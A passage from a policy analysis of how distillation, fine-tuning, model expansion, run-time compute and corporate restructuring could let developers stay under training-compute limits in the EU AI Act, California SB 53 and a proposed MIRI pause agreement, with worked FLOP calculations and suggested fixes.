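In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the teacher scores each token. The reward for each token is log p_T − log p_S, which is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student did. This corrects the student's own mistakes, but the developer needs the teacher's probabilities throughout training.

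### How much computing does it save?

Distillation has three costs. With N for parameters, D for tokens, and S and T for student and teacher, they are roughly

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The terms stand for training the student, running the teacher over the student's data, and training the teacher. Epoch AI points out that current policies typically count only the student's training.

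Busbridge and colleagues studied when distillation is worthwhile by training teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They judged each model by how well it predicted unseen web text, then fitted a formula that predicts a student's performance to within about 1 percent from its size, its training data and how well its teacher predicts text. The teacher's size and training data affected the student's performance only through how well the teacher predicted text.

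If a teacher model already exists, a student distilled from it learns more than it would from ordinary training with the same amount of student computing. Ordinary training catches up once that amount passes a threshold, which is higher for larger students. But when Busbridge and colleagues also counted the computing used to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training with the same total always produced the better model.

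For a rule-maker, distillation therefore mostly moves computing from the student to the teacher. The saving is real for a developer who gets the teacher for free, and for anyone under a rule that ignores the teacher. These experiments were tiny next to frontier training, but that matters less than usual here because some of the student runs used 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is inside the free band of the MIRI draft.

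The savings look larger for reasoning skills. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, together with six distilled models, which it made by fine-tuning existing open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved 47 percent. A longer reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the gap.

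DeepSeek's fine-tuning also took little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student was trained on each one twice, the run took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10 parameters) × (8 × 10^9 tokens) = 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 15 percent of what the MIRI draft allows without a report. Training the base model had already taken far more than that, and the gains from improving existing models are a separate subject.

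### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher beyond some point made the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a limited student to imitate, until the student can no longer benefit from them. *KDFP* (2026) reports something similar for small open models from the Pythia family. Moving from a teacher with 2.8 billion parameters to one with 6.9 billion largely failed to help, and the best average score fell by 1.3 percent.

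*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic results of that year. They used five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained a teacher at each size with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and paired every teacher with every student. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 77.7 percent with the smallest teacher and 87.3 percent with the largest. The 0.5-billion student did best with the 3-billion teacher, scoring 40.8 percent, compared with 37.7 percent with the 14-billion teacher. Overall, larger teachers helped up to about the student's own size and not much beyond.

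That seems to conflict with DeepSeek's result, where a 32-billion-parameter student gained a great deal from a teacher twenty times its size. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Bao and colleagues trained all their teachers on the same 14,800 problems, so a larger teacher had little advantage beyond its size, whereas R1 had received far more reinforcement learning than any of its students. R1's students also learned from complete written traces. A regulator therefore should not rely on the capacity gap to keep small models weak.

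Bao and colleagues found that in every pair where the student was the larger model, its best score exceeded the teacher's. The small teacher had learned how to approach the problems, and the larger student added knowledge from its own pre-training. A developer could therefore do less reinforcement learning by running it once on a small model and passing the skill on to larger ones. This does not get around a limit on pre-training, because the larger student still needs pre-training to acquire its knowledge. The gains did not accumulate when the researchers passed the skill along chains of increasingly large models. In every chain, the final student scored lower than it did when the smallest teacher taught it directly.

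*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's performance as a ceiling on the student's. But that study uses the teacher's outputs as the right answers, so a student that improved on its teacher would lose marks. Bao and colleagues scored both models against the correct solutions, which is a better test of whether a student can surpass its teacher. None of these studies shows a small student that is generally more capable than a much larger teacher.

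### The estimate of a tenfold saving

Legislators would benefit most from a single figure for how much compute distillation saves compared with ordinary training. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that reusing an existing model lets a developer match or even exceed its abilities with up to about ten times less compute, but the paper's examples measure quite different things.

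| Example | What the figure compares | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | Compute of student and teacher | 10 times |
| TinyBERT | Size of student and teacher | 7.5 times |
| DistilBERT | Size of student and teacher | 40 percent |
| MiniMA | Compute, distilled from LLaMA2-7B | 50 times |
| Kickstarted agents | Training steps to equal performance | 9.6 times |
| Reincarnated agents | Compute to match the earlier agent | 10 to 15 times |
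| Language models in their chart | Compute to equal performance | 60 percent |

Kickstarting and reincarnation are ways of reusing trained agents in reinforcement learning. They come closest to a factor of ten in a fair comparison, but they do not involve language models.

Most of the language-model examples compare the student with its teacher. A student a tenth of the size is a tenfold saving only if it is as good as the teacher, and it is usually somewhat worse. The size of the saving also depends on the measure, as DistilBERT shows. Pistillo and Villalobos cite it for a 40 percent cut in size, a factor of 1.7. According to Epoch AI, the same model kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the compute, a factor of 33. Neither figure measures how much compute it would have taken to train an equally good model without a teacher.

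A chart in Pistillo and Villalobos shows that the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5. This is their best-supported figure for language models, and it leaves out the teacher's compute. A factor of ten is defensible as a cautious upper bound, and DeepSeek's results suggest that the true factor could be high for reasoning, but a rule-maker who adopts ten would be relying on judgement rather than measurement.

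### Where the teacher comes from

Suppose first that the teacher predates the pause. Many models above 10^24 FLOP already have open weights, and anyone who has downloaded one can distil it without asking a company for access. The abilities already exist, so a student mostly reduces the computing power needed to run them. That still matters to a regime that monitors large clusters, because a compact student can run on unmonitored hardware. The student also gives developers a better starting point for further training. But distilling old teachers cannot by itself get anyone far past the frontier as it stood when the pause began.

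A teacher trained above the threshold and never released is more worrying. Pistillo and Villalobos call it an "incognito" model, which the developer keeps in-house while selling only a student below the threshold. They note that the tactic's success depends on how thoroughly authorities verify compute reports and whether they look for models that never reach the market. Given what Busbridge and colleagues found about purpose-built teachers, the tactic makes no sense as a way to save computing, only as a way to profit from computing that the developer would rather not declare.

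Under a ban, the hidden teacher is illegal, so chip controls are still the main defence. Sixteen H100s would need about 20 years to train a teacher of 10^25 FLOP. The student matters because it lets a developer openly use capabilities from an illegal run in a small model that appears lawful. A carve-out could lead to the same result without concealment. If the authority lets a medical model exceed 10^24 FLOP, its developer could use it to write training data for a general-purpose student. The limits in Article IV of the MIRI draft would not stop this, because they apply to training runs and not to how a model's outputs are used.

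The teacher may also belong to a competitor that sells access to it. The buyer gets text rather than weights, and the competitor's terms probably forbid training on that text. This practice became a major dispute in 2026.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of running large distillation campaigns against its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns mainly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. Anthropic said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee the same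 month that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from its models.

The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reported in September that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total. The exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million a day.

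In the same month, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), also issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that distillation was the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data taken from other models. A FLOP count that covers only the student's run similarly leaves out the compute used to produce that data.

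None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly or answered requests for comment when TechInformed published its report. The evidence comes from parties with a stake in the accusations. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its attributions rest on account data that outsiders cannot examine. The advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1. Later versions of V3 might have learned from them, but R1 as released in January 2025 cannot have. Fortune (2026) also noted the difficulty of separating wrongdoing from standard industry practice, and Anthropic itself describes distillation as widespread and legitimate when a company applies it to its own models.

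The exchange counts show that somebody was collecting data on a large scale, but they don't measure how much ability the students gained. Training on such data takes little compute, which is enough to matter for a pause. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, training a 30-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, that would be a free run.

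Suppliers can make distillation harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. That estimate can cover only harvesting the company can measure. 许 adds that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away, and that it warned they could move to a less protected supplier. A pause could remove the incentive to switch by giving every supplier the same duty to guard against distillation.

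### What the EU counts

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 contain the most detailed rule on this. They partly fill a gap in the AI Act, which had no specific provision on reused models when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote. To decide whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, a provider must include the computing used to generate synthetic data (training data generated by a model) unless that data is publicly accessible. This includes the computing used for discarded samples. If a teacher model generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

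The provider may leave out the computing used to train the teacher or to generate synthetic data that anyone can access. The Commission exempts this public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other text on the web. This broad count applies only to the test for the most advanced models. For all others, training compute means the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters.

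Generating data can cost a lot. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about 25 percent of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case that used GPT-4o as the teacher. Training the teacher usually costs much more than generating the data.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher then generates 10 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. The developer keeps the best 2 trillion of these tokens, adds 8 trillion tokens of ordinary web text, and trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on the mixture, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

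| What the rule counts | Student's total, in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own run | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| That run and the kept samples | 1.6 × 10^24 | No |
| EU rule, data kept private | 3.2 × 10^24 | No |
| EU rule, data published | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Everything, including the teacher's training | 1.22 × 10^25 | Yes |

The same thing can happen under the MIRI draft. If every figure is divided by ten, inspectors could approve both training runs even though the whole project exceeds 10^24 FLOP. If every figure is divided by a thousand instead, both runs are in the free band, while the whole project takes 1.22 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating text with the teacher doesn't update any parameters, so it is arguably not a training run and the draft would not count it.

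Publishing the data cuts the European total by more than half. The exemption makes sense for text that a developer finds on the web, but not for text that it generated itself and then posted. The Commission could close this gap by applying the exemption only to data from unrelated parties. A smaller ambiguity is that discarded samples count but failed experiments in generating data do not, so a developer with many rejected answers has some freedom in how to classify them. The rule is also difficult to apply when a developer rents the teacher model. The developer ought to include the computing used to generate private data that it bought, but it usually does not know how large the supplier's model is.

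### Should the teacher's compute count?

Adding the teacher's training to the student's total would catch the example above, but it is less clear that a regulator should do this. The teacher was lawful and the student is probably weaker, so the developer has technically exceeded the limit without obtaining a model more capable than the rules allow. The sum matters more when there are several teachers. A developer could train ten specialists, each just below the limit, and distil them into one student that combines their skills. The scaling studies described above used one teacher at a time, so they provide little evidence of how well this would work.

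Counting the teacher's compute in full would also cover far too many models. A hospital might use a frontier model to label 10,000 medical notes and then train a tiny classifier on the labels. With the teacher's compute included, the classifier would count as a run of more than 10^25 FLOP, and a pause would prohibit it. A rule that counts the teacher in full therefore needs a minimum, such as an amount of teacher-written data or a student size, below which the teacher's compute is not counted.

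Pistillo and Villalobos propose instead that a student should fall under the same duties as its teacher whenever the teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student itself used. This would work well against a hidden teacher in a pause, because every model distilled from an illegal teacher would also be illegal, and nobody would have to add up the compute. The proposal does not cover the worked example, where the teacher is below the limit. It would also be almost unenforceable for teachers that predate the pause, because their outputs are all over the web and a developer can train on them unknowingly.

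New York's legislature adopted a version of this idea in the RAISE bill, which it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model itself cost more than $5 million in compute, a minimum that would have exempted the hospital. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's SB 53, which has no separate clause for distilled models. The definitions changed, and the law identifies large developers by annual revenue instead of spending on compute. It is uncertain whether the distillation clause survived those changes, so the bill is useful as a model for drafting but can't be relied on as an example of law in force.

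Pistillo and Villalobos also propose lowering the threshold for distilled models by the factor of compute that distillation saves. With their factor of ten, the European threshold would drop to 10^24 FLOP and cover the student in the example. With the factor of 2.5 that their language-model data supports, it would drop to 4 × 10^24, and the student would stay below it even with all its private data counted. Whether the student is covered therefore depends on the savings factor, which is the least certain number in the argument. In the MIRI draft, a tenfold reduction would lower the upper limit of the free band to 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in about 18 hours.

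A discounted limit for distilled models is attractive because an inspector needs to establish only whether a developer used distillation, not which teacher it used or how large that teacher was. But so many developers now train on model-written text that the lower limit would apply to most new language models. A rule-maker who expects this would do better to lower the general limit from the start, which would also remove the incentive to hide where the data came from.

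## How far can permitted fine-tunes and heavier use at run time carry an existing model?

A developer with a capable model can improve it without training another from scratch, by fine-tuning it, enlarging it and continuing training, or using more computing power on each answer. All three methods build on pre-training that the developer or someone else has already done. During a pause, developers would have plenty of models to start from, because nobody can recall the open ones.

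### Why a rule-maker would permit fine-tuning

If a pause authorizes one kind of language-model training as a class, that kind will probably be fine-tuning, because there is too much of it to license. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than a million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, over 80,000 of them modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most fine-tunes also use little compute, typically less than 1 percent of the amount used in pre-training and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. And a safety regulator wants some fine-tuning done, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests.

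The case for permitting fine-tuning also depends on the usual view that pre-training creates a model's abilities and fine-tuning only brings them out or adapts them to a task. Pistillo and Villalobos accepted this view for most cases but noted an exception, a method called UL2R that had greatly improved performance on practical tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws built around the scale of pre-training would lose their effect if developers found other ways to improve their models, which they have since done.

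### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers then began using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which trained models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48 percent. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, o1 scored 95 percent and GPT-4o scored 50. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed almost nothing. It isn't certain that o1 started from GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from o1's longer reasoning on each question.

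DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case because its base model is known. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10 percent to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

In 2025 Epoch AI found that the compute spent on this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that pace it would rise from 1 percent of pre-training compute to an equal amount in less than a year, and then it would have to slow because developers would run out of chips. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes GPT-5's smaller total partly to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training, where extra compute brought better returns. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used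 GPT-4o as their base. If so, 18 months of progress in OpenAI's flagship models came from work that a rule-maker might have classed as fine-tuning.

A company can also do this to somebody else's model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the software company Cursor, describes a programming model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pre-training on mostly code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The resulting model scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, two tests of practical software work, comparable to the best systems of the time. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. By that figure, Cursor's modification used about three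 times as much compute as the original training.

Composer 2.5 followed in May, built from the same Kimi weights. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) attributes 85 percent of the model's total compute to Cursor, nearly six times what was used to train Kimi. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Composer 2.5 and its predecessor both specialize in programming, so they don't show that post-training can raise every ability this far. But programming is one of the abilities that matter most to a pause, since AI research consists largely of writing and running code.

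Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. One test is to give a model K attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only made the model more reliable, its average score would rise while this best-of-K score stayed flat, and a regulator could estimate how far fine-tuning might take a model by sampling the original many times. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, both scores rose throughout training. That is one company's result on its own evaluation tasks, but it makes the original model's best-of-K score unsafe to use as an upper bound on what fine-tuning can achieve.

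The philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning will not carry models very far. In pre-training a model learns something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens only to learn whether the final answer was right. Ord's argument is compatible with Epoch AI's finding of high returns if the early gains take little compute and the later ones take a lot. That would be awkward for a rule-maker, because the early gains are the ones that would fit under a limit.

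### Four limits on modifying a model

Existing laws and proposals limit modifications in four ways. The table applies each type of limit to a small model, a model like DeepSeek-V3, and one of the largest models of 2025. For SB 53, it shows how much compute is left before the total reaches 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Original of 10^23 FLOP | Original of 3 × 10^24 | Original of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
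| EU guidelines, one third | 3.3 × 10^22 | 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15 percent | 1.5 × 10^22 | 4.5 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| MIRI draft, flat limit | 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| California SB 53, total | About 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^25 | None |

A company that passes the European limit takes on a provider's duties. Under the proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning that passes the limit starts to count towards a reporting threshold. Only the MIRI draft prohibits a run that passes its limit.

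R1-Zero shows how much the choice of limit matters. Its training used a fifth of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6 × 10^23. If another company had done this training on DeepSeek's model, it would have stayed below the European limit but exceeded the 15 percent limit and used six times the compute that the MIRI draft allows in one run.

Relative limits work poorly for a pause because they give the most room to whoever modifies the largest model. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a limit of one third of the original compute is 170 times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether. The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, so a flat limit would treat large models more strictly. That is a sensible reason when deciding who should write documentation, but a pause has good reason to be stricter with the largest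 models.

The Commission also sets fixed limits for modifiers who don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. These are 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original ranks among the most advanced models and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. For a model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP whose developer published nothing, the fixed limit is about fifty times stricter than the normal one, so modifiers have a reason to find out what they are building on. In July 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to pass the one-third mark and called the test forward-looking, but eight months later Composer 2 passed it ninefold.

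The MIRI draft's flat limit of 10^23 FLOP is the strictest for large models, and MIRI's May *Summary* (2026) of the agreement kept it unchanged. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so training takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, and a run would reach the limit after about 520 billion tokens. Cursor could not have made Composer 2 in a single run of that size. But because the draft doesn't add runs together, sixty unreported runs of just under 10^22 FLOP would use about as much compute as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and sixteen H100s could finish them in a little over 14 months. If the limit applied to the sum of all post-training on a model, the sixty runs would together be illegal.

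SB 53 does use a sum, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* confirms, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that the person has used or intends to use. A company that adds a little training to someone else's model therefore probably isn't a frontier developer, even though the model's total is above 10^26 operations.

### Where the 15 percent comes from

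Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. They measured improvement by test loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and took their data from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues on the model Chinchilla. The loss there has a standard deviation of about 1 percent, so they required a fall of 2 percent. They then treated loss as a simple power of compute:

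loss = k × C^(−0.15)

For the loss to fall to 98 percent of its old value, compute must grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4 percent, which they rounded up to 15 to avoid false positives.

The calculation leaves out part of the scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is parameters and D is tokens. The constant 1.69 is a floor that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable, and the exponent of 0.15 describes only the part of the loss above it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.94, with only 0.25 above the floor. Fine-tuning adds tokens and leaves the parameter count alone. To cut Chinchilla's loss by 2 percent, a developer would have to raise the total to about 3.7 trillion tokens, an increase in compute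 of roughly 160 percent.

By its own criterion, the limit should be about ten times higher. But test loss is a bad guide to reinforcement learning, which barely aims at predicting web text. Reinforcement learning brought o1 large gains for perhaps less than 10 percent extra compute, which suggests the limit should be below 15 percent. Fifteen percent may still be a reasonable compromise, but the scaling law doesn't support it.

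The paper's example also has a problem. It uses the American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, set by an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and concludes that the 15 percent rule would cover models developed with 1.5 × 10^25. But adding 15 percent to such a model gives only 1.7 × 10^25. A developer would have to start from 8.7 × 10^25 to reach 10^26 with a 15 percent fine-tune. The figure of 1.5 × 10^25 is 15 percent of the threshold, so the paper probably confuses the size of the fine-tune with the size of the model.

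The most useful part of the proposal is that its 15 percent limit applies "in one instance or in the aggregate", so a developer who fine-tunes twice at 10 percent has exceeded it. The European one-third test has no such wording.

### Eight steps of just under one third

Suppose a company modifies an open model using slightly less than a third of the compute that trained it, then publishes the result. A second company does the same to the new version, and so on for eight steps. If each company measures its third against the total compute behind the version it modifies, every step multiplies that total by almost 4/3. If they all measure it against the first model's compute, every step adds slightly less than a third of that original amount.

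| Steps | Each version is the new original | The first model stays the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 2.33 |
| 8 | (4/3)^8 = 9.99 | 1 + 8/3 = 3.67 |

If the reference moves to the latest model after each modification, the eighth company in a chain could by itself use 2.5 times the compute of the first model and still count as a minor modifier. A chain that began with a model trained on 10^24 FLOP would end with a total just below 10^25 FLOP.

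The Commission's text fits the fixed reference better. It compares the modification with "the original model" and refers to that model's "original provider". A company that stays below a third doesn't become a provider, so the version it passes on still has the first developer as its only provider. The reasoning behind the test also supports a fixed reference. The Commission made the limit relative because larger models need more compute for the same modification, and eight fine-tunes don't make a model larger. But the guidelines never define "original", and a lawyer could argue that it means the model as the modifier received it.

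Even with a fixed reference, the guidelines test each modification separately and have no provision for adding up the work of different companies. Eight companies modifying a model in turn could therefore take it to 3.67 times its original compute without any of them becoming a provider. A single provider can't do this with its own model, because everything it does counts as development of the same model. It is also unclear whether a downstream company that modifies a model twice should add the two modifications together, though an authority would surely say so.

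The gap can matter after only one step. If training the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25, above the European threshold for the most advanced models. But the second company's addition is only 32 percent of the original compute, so under the one-third test it isn't a provider and has nothing to notify. The first developer did none of the extra training. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative, but only if it learns about the model.

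The final guidelines also call the one-third figure only an "indicative criterion" and limit the test to downstream companies, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, and a chain of eight large fine-tunes plausibly does. The Commission could therefore act against an obvious chain, but honest modifiers have little certainty, and a criminal prohibition would need a more definite rule.

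### Enlarging a trained model

Fine-tuning keeps a model's size fixed, which limits how much further training can achieve. A developer can remove this limit through model expansion, which means building a larger network, filling part of it with the parameters of a smaller trained model, and training the whole. The new parts may be copies of existing layers, neurons derived from old ones, or untrained additions. Because part of the network is already trained, the larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch.

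Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving in compute at 20 to 76 percent, based on half a dozen studies. The 76 percent figure comes from applying a method called Mango to DeiT-B, an image classifier, but Mango saved only 39 and 60 percent on two language models. Another method, LiGO, saved 45 percent on one language model and 23 percent on another. The range for language models is closer to 20 to 60 percent, and that range comes mostly from models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. The saving at frontier scale could be quite different.

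Saving 50 percent of the compute would let a developer match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest lowering the European threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. The EU's rules already cover the simpler method of keeping the small model and the expansion each below the threshold, because compute used to train inherited weights counts toward the total.

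The MIRI draft doesn't specify whether an enlarged copy of an old model is still the same AI. A developer who doubles the size of an old model could therefore call the result a new AI at the start of its pre-training, and claim the pre-training limit of 10^24 FLOP instead of the post-training limit of 10^23. The simplest fix is to treat every run that starts from existing weights as post-training, however many parameters the developer has added.

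### More computing for each answer

Running a model doesn't change its parameters, so it isn't training under any of these rules. The MIRI draft also excludes prompting from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Scher and colleagues explain that controls on running models would be more invasive, and that governments would need them only once someone had trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm when used, which the draft is meant to prevent by stopping training before that point.

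A user can spend extra computing by letting the model reason for longer or by asking it the same question many times. Repeated sampling follows a simple formula. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The user still has to recognize the right answer. This is easy when a program can test the code or check the proof, and much harder for an essay or a business plan.

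The exchange rates that Pistillo and Villalobos give come from work of 2022 to 2024. Raising the computing per request by a factor of 100 to 1,000 could replace a factor of about 100 in training, after which most abilities stopped improving. In mathematics and programming, a factor of 100,000 to a million could replace a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. At the lower of these rates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with a thousand times the normal computing would perform like a model of 10^26. (The paper's own example describes an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP as a factor of 1,000, but it is 10,000.)

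These rates mostly predate models trained to reason and are too old to put in a law. Newer results tend to combine the effects of several changes. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 came from both extra training and longer thinking, and Epoch AI shows that o3 did much better with tools, which took no further training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges many uncertainties about how computing in post-training and at run time affects performance. Rule-makers can be fairly confident that the effect is large for tasks with checkable answers, but they have no current figure for converting one kind of computing into the other.

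The usual reassurance about heavier use at run time is that it costs too much to offer widely. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but pays for run-time computing with every answer. A company with millions of customers can't use a thousand times as much computing for each of them. But the same article finds that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast, and people designing a pause also have to consider users who need only a few very good answers.

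Hardware limits don't constrain such users much. A model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP has around 90 billion parameters and needs about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Even with a thousand times that compute for each token of the final answer, sixteen H100s running at 40 percent utilization would produce about 35 final-answer tokens per second. The limit on unmonitored clusters therefore restricts how many people one cluster can serve, but a single research group could use the model at this level all day.

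### When counting run-time computing burdens ordinary users

Adding all run-time computing to a model's total would wrongly catch the operators of popular chatbots. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token reply, so it would reach 10^22 FLOP after 50 million replies. A popular chatbot can write that many ordinary replies in a day.

Pistillo and Villalobos avoid this by counting only the computing per request that exceeds the efficient level for a model of that size. But a programming agent that works through a million tokens uses a thousand times as much computing as the chatbot does for one reply. A rule based on how people used models in 2023 would flag this, though it is now ordinary office work. Someone would also have to measure individual requests, which is intrusive for users and nearly impossible for open models on private machines.

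Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead proposes capping the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, alongside a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training. The speed cap equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, so it would not affect hobbyists or hospitals. But it applies to the whole cluster that runs the model. Read literally, it could restrict a popular service that gives short answers to millions of people, while a laboratory using a thousand times the usual compute on each of a few hard problems would stay far below the cap.

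A regulator could deal with much of this before anyone uses the model. Inspectors evaluating a model for approval can test it with tools, long reasoning and many attempts per problem, and base their decision on the best result. This puts no burden on users and needs no exchange rate. But it works only for models that inspectors see, so the rule-maker would have to set the training limit for the unmonitored band low enough to leave a margin for heavy use.

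## What changes when training is spread over affiliates, partners or countries?

The chain of eight modifying companies works because the one-third test applies to each company separately. Any limit set per legal person has this weakness, since a developer can multiply the limit by registering more companies, which takes little time or money.

The MIRI draft allows any number of training runs below 10^22 FLOP. One obvious fix is a yearly allowance for each developer, so a rule-maker could easily end up with such a limit.

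### One parent and four subsidiaries

Suppose the allowance is 10^23 FLOP a year and a company owns sixteen H100s. At the rates in the MIRI draft, the chips use up the allowance in 73 days. The company has also set up four subsidiaries. On day 74, the first subsidiary rents the same cluster, loads the parent's weights and trains for another 73 days with the same engineers. The other three then continue the training in turn. By the end of the year, the model has used 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, slightly more than Covenant-72B.

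Whether the group has broken the rule depends on what the regulator adds up. The last column shows the case where the parent sold the subsidiaries to their managers beforehand and everyone kept to the plan.

| What the regulator adds up | Total if the parent owns all four | Total if the parent has sold them |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's training | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| A developer's training and its affiliates' | 5 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
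| All training behind the model | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |

Counting all the training behind a model works best here because it doesn't depend on who owns whom. But a pause would still need rules on who keeps the count and who answers for a breach. If that is whoever makes the last run, a group can give that run to a subsidiary with no assets. A total for each model also misses a group that uses its five allowances to train five separate models and keeps the best one.

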